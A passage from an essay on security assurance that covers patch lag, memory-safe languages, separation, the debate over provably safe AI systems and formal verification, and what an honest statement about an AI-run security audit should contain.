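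However, the number of flaws can change. Developers keep adding code to Firefox, and even in a program that nobody edits, harmless behaviour can become a flaw when its surroundings change, as software control of voltage did once Intel introduced enclaves. It is therefore reasonable to hope that in stable code, flaws of known classes are finite, such as memory errors in an old library, but we do not know what to count for classes that nobody has described.

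Locked-down consumer devices give some reason for optimism. A commenter on *The primary sources of near-term cybersecurity risk* argues that flaws depend on skill and resources and are not inevitable. He writes that twenty-five years ago people broke the locks on every phone and games console, but that nobody had published a complete jailbreak for iOS 17 or 18 on an iPhone 14 or 15, though he accepts that private ones may exist. Apple has also fixed flaws in both versions that it said attackers may already have used, so the lack of a public jailbreak mostly shows that such attacks have become rare and expensive.

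### Repairs lag behind discoveries

The first step of the argument overstates defenders' progress, because developers have not repaired most of the flaws AI auditors find. By November 2026, they had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. An attacker no better than the auditors could find many of the unpatched flaws.

Hardware repairs are slower because they pass through several companies. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* describes two attacks, Mior and Skyfall, that researchers made public in November 2026. Both let the operator of a cloud server read data inside virtual machines that AMD's processors are meant to protect from that operator. AMD's fixes are dated 12 August. It planned to give server makers complete firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, after the Mior attack was already public. Fixes for embedded chips were planned for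 later still. Customers then have to get the update from their server's maker.

Some systems never get fixed. AMD will not patch its older chips against the attack Domas published, and one flaw in a T-Head processor has no workable fix. Even an accurate report that lists every flaw may leave the owners of these systems exposed to attackers of ordinary skill.

### Removing a whole class

Defenders can change a design so that a class of flaw cannot occur, which is better than hunting for instances of it. For memory corruption, *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) recommends avoiding the class altogether by using a different programming language. The alternative it gives is proving the code correct, which takes an enormous amount of time.

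Memory-safe languages check or restrict every use of memory, so an ordinary programming mistake cannot overflow a buffer. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, after it started writing most new code in such languages. This protection does not depend on the attacker's skill, because even an expert cannot exploit an overflow that does not exist.

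It does depend on the compiler and the hardware. Java is memory-safe, for example, but random bit flips can still break its protections.

Separation can also remove a class of vulnerability. Two customers whose programs run on different computers have no shared cache through which to spy on each other. *Uphold Voluntarism*, an essay on digital defence, contrasts physical walls, which enough force can always break, with computing, where "perfect boundaries are cheap and plentiful". One of its examples is the way modern processors separate programs' memory. Meltdown crossed that boundary, which shows that chips can enforce a perfect rule imperfectly. Separate computers are a stronger boundary but cost more, and even they would not have stopped the eavesdroppers on Varick Street, who worked from another building.

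Engineers can also retire a protocol. Since 2025 James Kettle has urged websites to stop using HTTP/1.1, the older version of the web's main protocol, between their own servers. HTTP/2 marks the length of each message unambiguously, which removes the usual cause of request smuggling. But the HTTP/2 Bomb exploits features of the newer protocol, so switching replaces a well-studied class of flaw with some less familiar ones. The switch may still be worthwhile, but an audit of the old system can't show whether the replacement is secure.

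These changes are the best available defense against a stronger attacker. The attacker can then exploit only the design's assumptions, which a reviewer can at least write down.

### The dispute over provable safety

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed extending this approach to every system that matters. In *Provably Safe Systems*, they argue that no attacker, however intelligent, can do what has been mathematically proved impossible. People would not need to trust or understand the AI that writes a program and its proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a small, simple program can do the checking. They also want hardware that runs only if it receives proof that its instructions meet agreed rules.

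Andrew Dickson answered in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the threats are in the physical world. Applying a proof to a real machine requires an accurate model of the machine and measurements showing that the particular machine fits the model. He argued that the world is too complicated to get either for the most serious threats, and he doubted that AI would change this soon enough.

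Nora Ammann co-wrote a 2024 position paper on a related approach called guaranteed safe AI. Replying to critics in 2025, she argued that the approach offers a guarantee relative to a stated model, not certainty about the world, and that engineers can make the model cautious instead of complete. Bridge builders do something similar when they design for heavier lorries than anyone expects.

That reply is sensible for known dangers, but a safety margin covers only the quantities somebody thought to include. A cautious estimate of how often a memory cell fails by itself would not have covered a program that deliberately makes neighbouring cells fail. Dickson is right that this gap remains, though Tegmark and Omohundro are also right that a proof about software can rule out whole classes of flaw for every attacker whose actions fall within the proof's model.

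Formal assurance also faces a practical objection. *Security Mindset*, an essay based on more than twenty years of software security failures, reports that development teams sometimes manage to test 95 percent of their code, but only with heroic effort, and that formal assurance needs far more. The essay also invokes the halting problem, the theorem that no general method can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but engineers need proofs only for the particular programs they write, and seL4 shows that they can get them. AI systems have also become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2024, so the effort required is a weaker objection than it was.

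Researchers are now applying proofs to Spectre as well. *Triosecuris* (2026) presents a formally verified protection against attackers who use speculation to redirect a program. How well such a protection works in practice depends on whether its model of speculation matches real chips. Retpoline and the defences that followed it are a reason to keep testing the chips too.

### What an honest assurance statement contains

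Much of the false assurance comes from how people describe a result. Intel told Trujillo and Yan that its guidance already covered Interrupt Injection, but the researchers found that the guidance does not mention interrupts, so a customer who had followed it could not have known about this attack. Arm told the researchers that the attack counts as "passive leakage", which the company does not actively protect against. Customers can plan around that position, though it may disappoint them.

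Cloudflare's description of its new defences is a better model. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that one defence stops the particular attack they used but "is not a complete Spectre mitigation", and that other variants may still work.

An unclaimed bounty can also give false assurance. *Security Mindset* suggests that if nobody claims a large bounty, this is some evidence that the target is sound. But that evidence covers only people who could have found a flaw and wanted the money, and not, for example, a spy agency that would keep a working attack secret.

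This invented example is a bad statement:

> Frontier AI has audited our payment system and found no remaining vulnerabilities. Customers are safe from even the most advanced attackers.

It gives no version, classes of flaw, method of checking or amount of effort, and its second sentence does not follow from its first. An honest statement about the same invented system could read:

> In September 2026 we ran two AI auditors 100 times each on version 4.2 of the payment server, with access to its source code. They searched for memory errors, injection flaws and missing permission checks. We confirmed memory errors with AddressSanitizer, injection flaws with harmless test commands, and permission errors by using one test account to request another's data. The last 50 runs produced no new confirmed flaw. Nine of the 31 flaws we confirmed are still unrepaired, and we list them below. We considered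 an attacker who can send requests over the internet but cannot run programs on our servers or physically access them. We did not test for timing leaks, processor flaws or weaknesses in our suppliers' software. This audit provides no evidence about kinds of flaw that our auditors and checks cannot recognise, and a more capable auditor may find more. We will repeat it when we change the server or get access to a better model.

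The second version is less comforting, but a customer can act on it. For example, a bank that rents space on a shared server would see that the audit did not cover attacks from other programs on that server, and could pay for its own machine.
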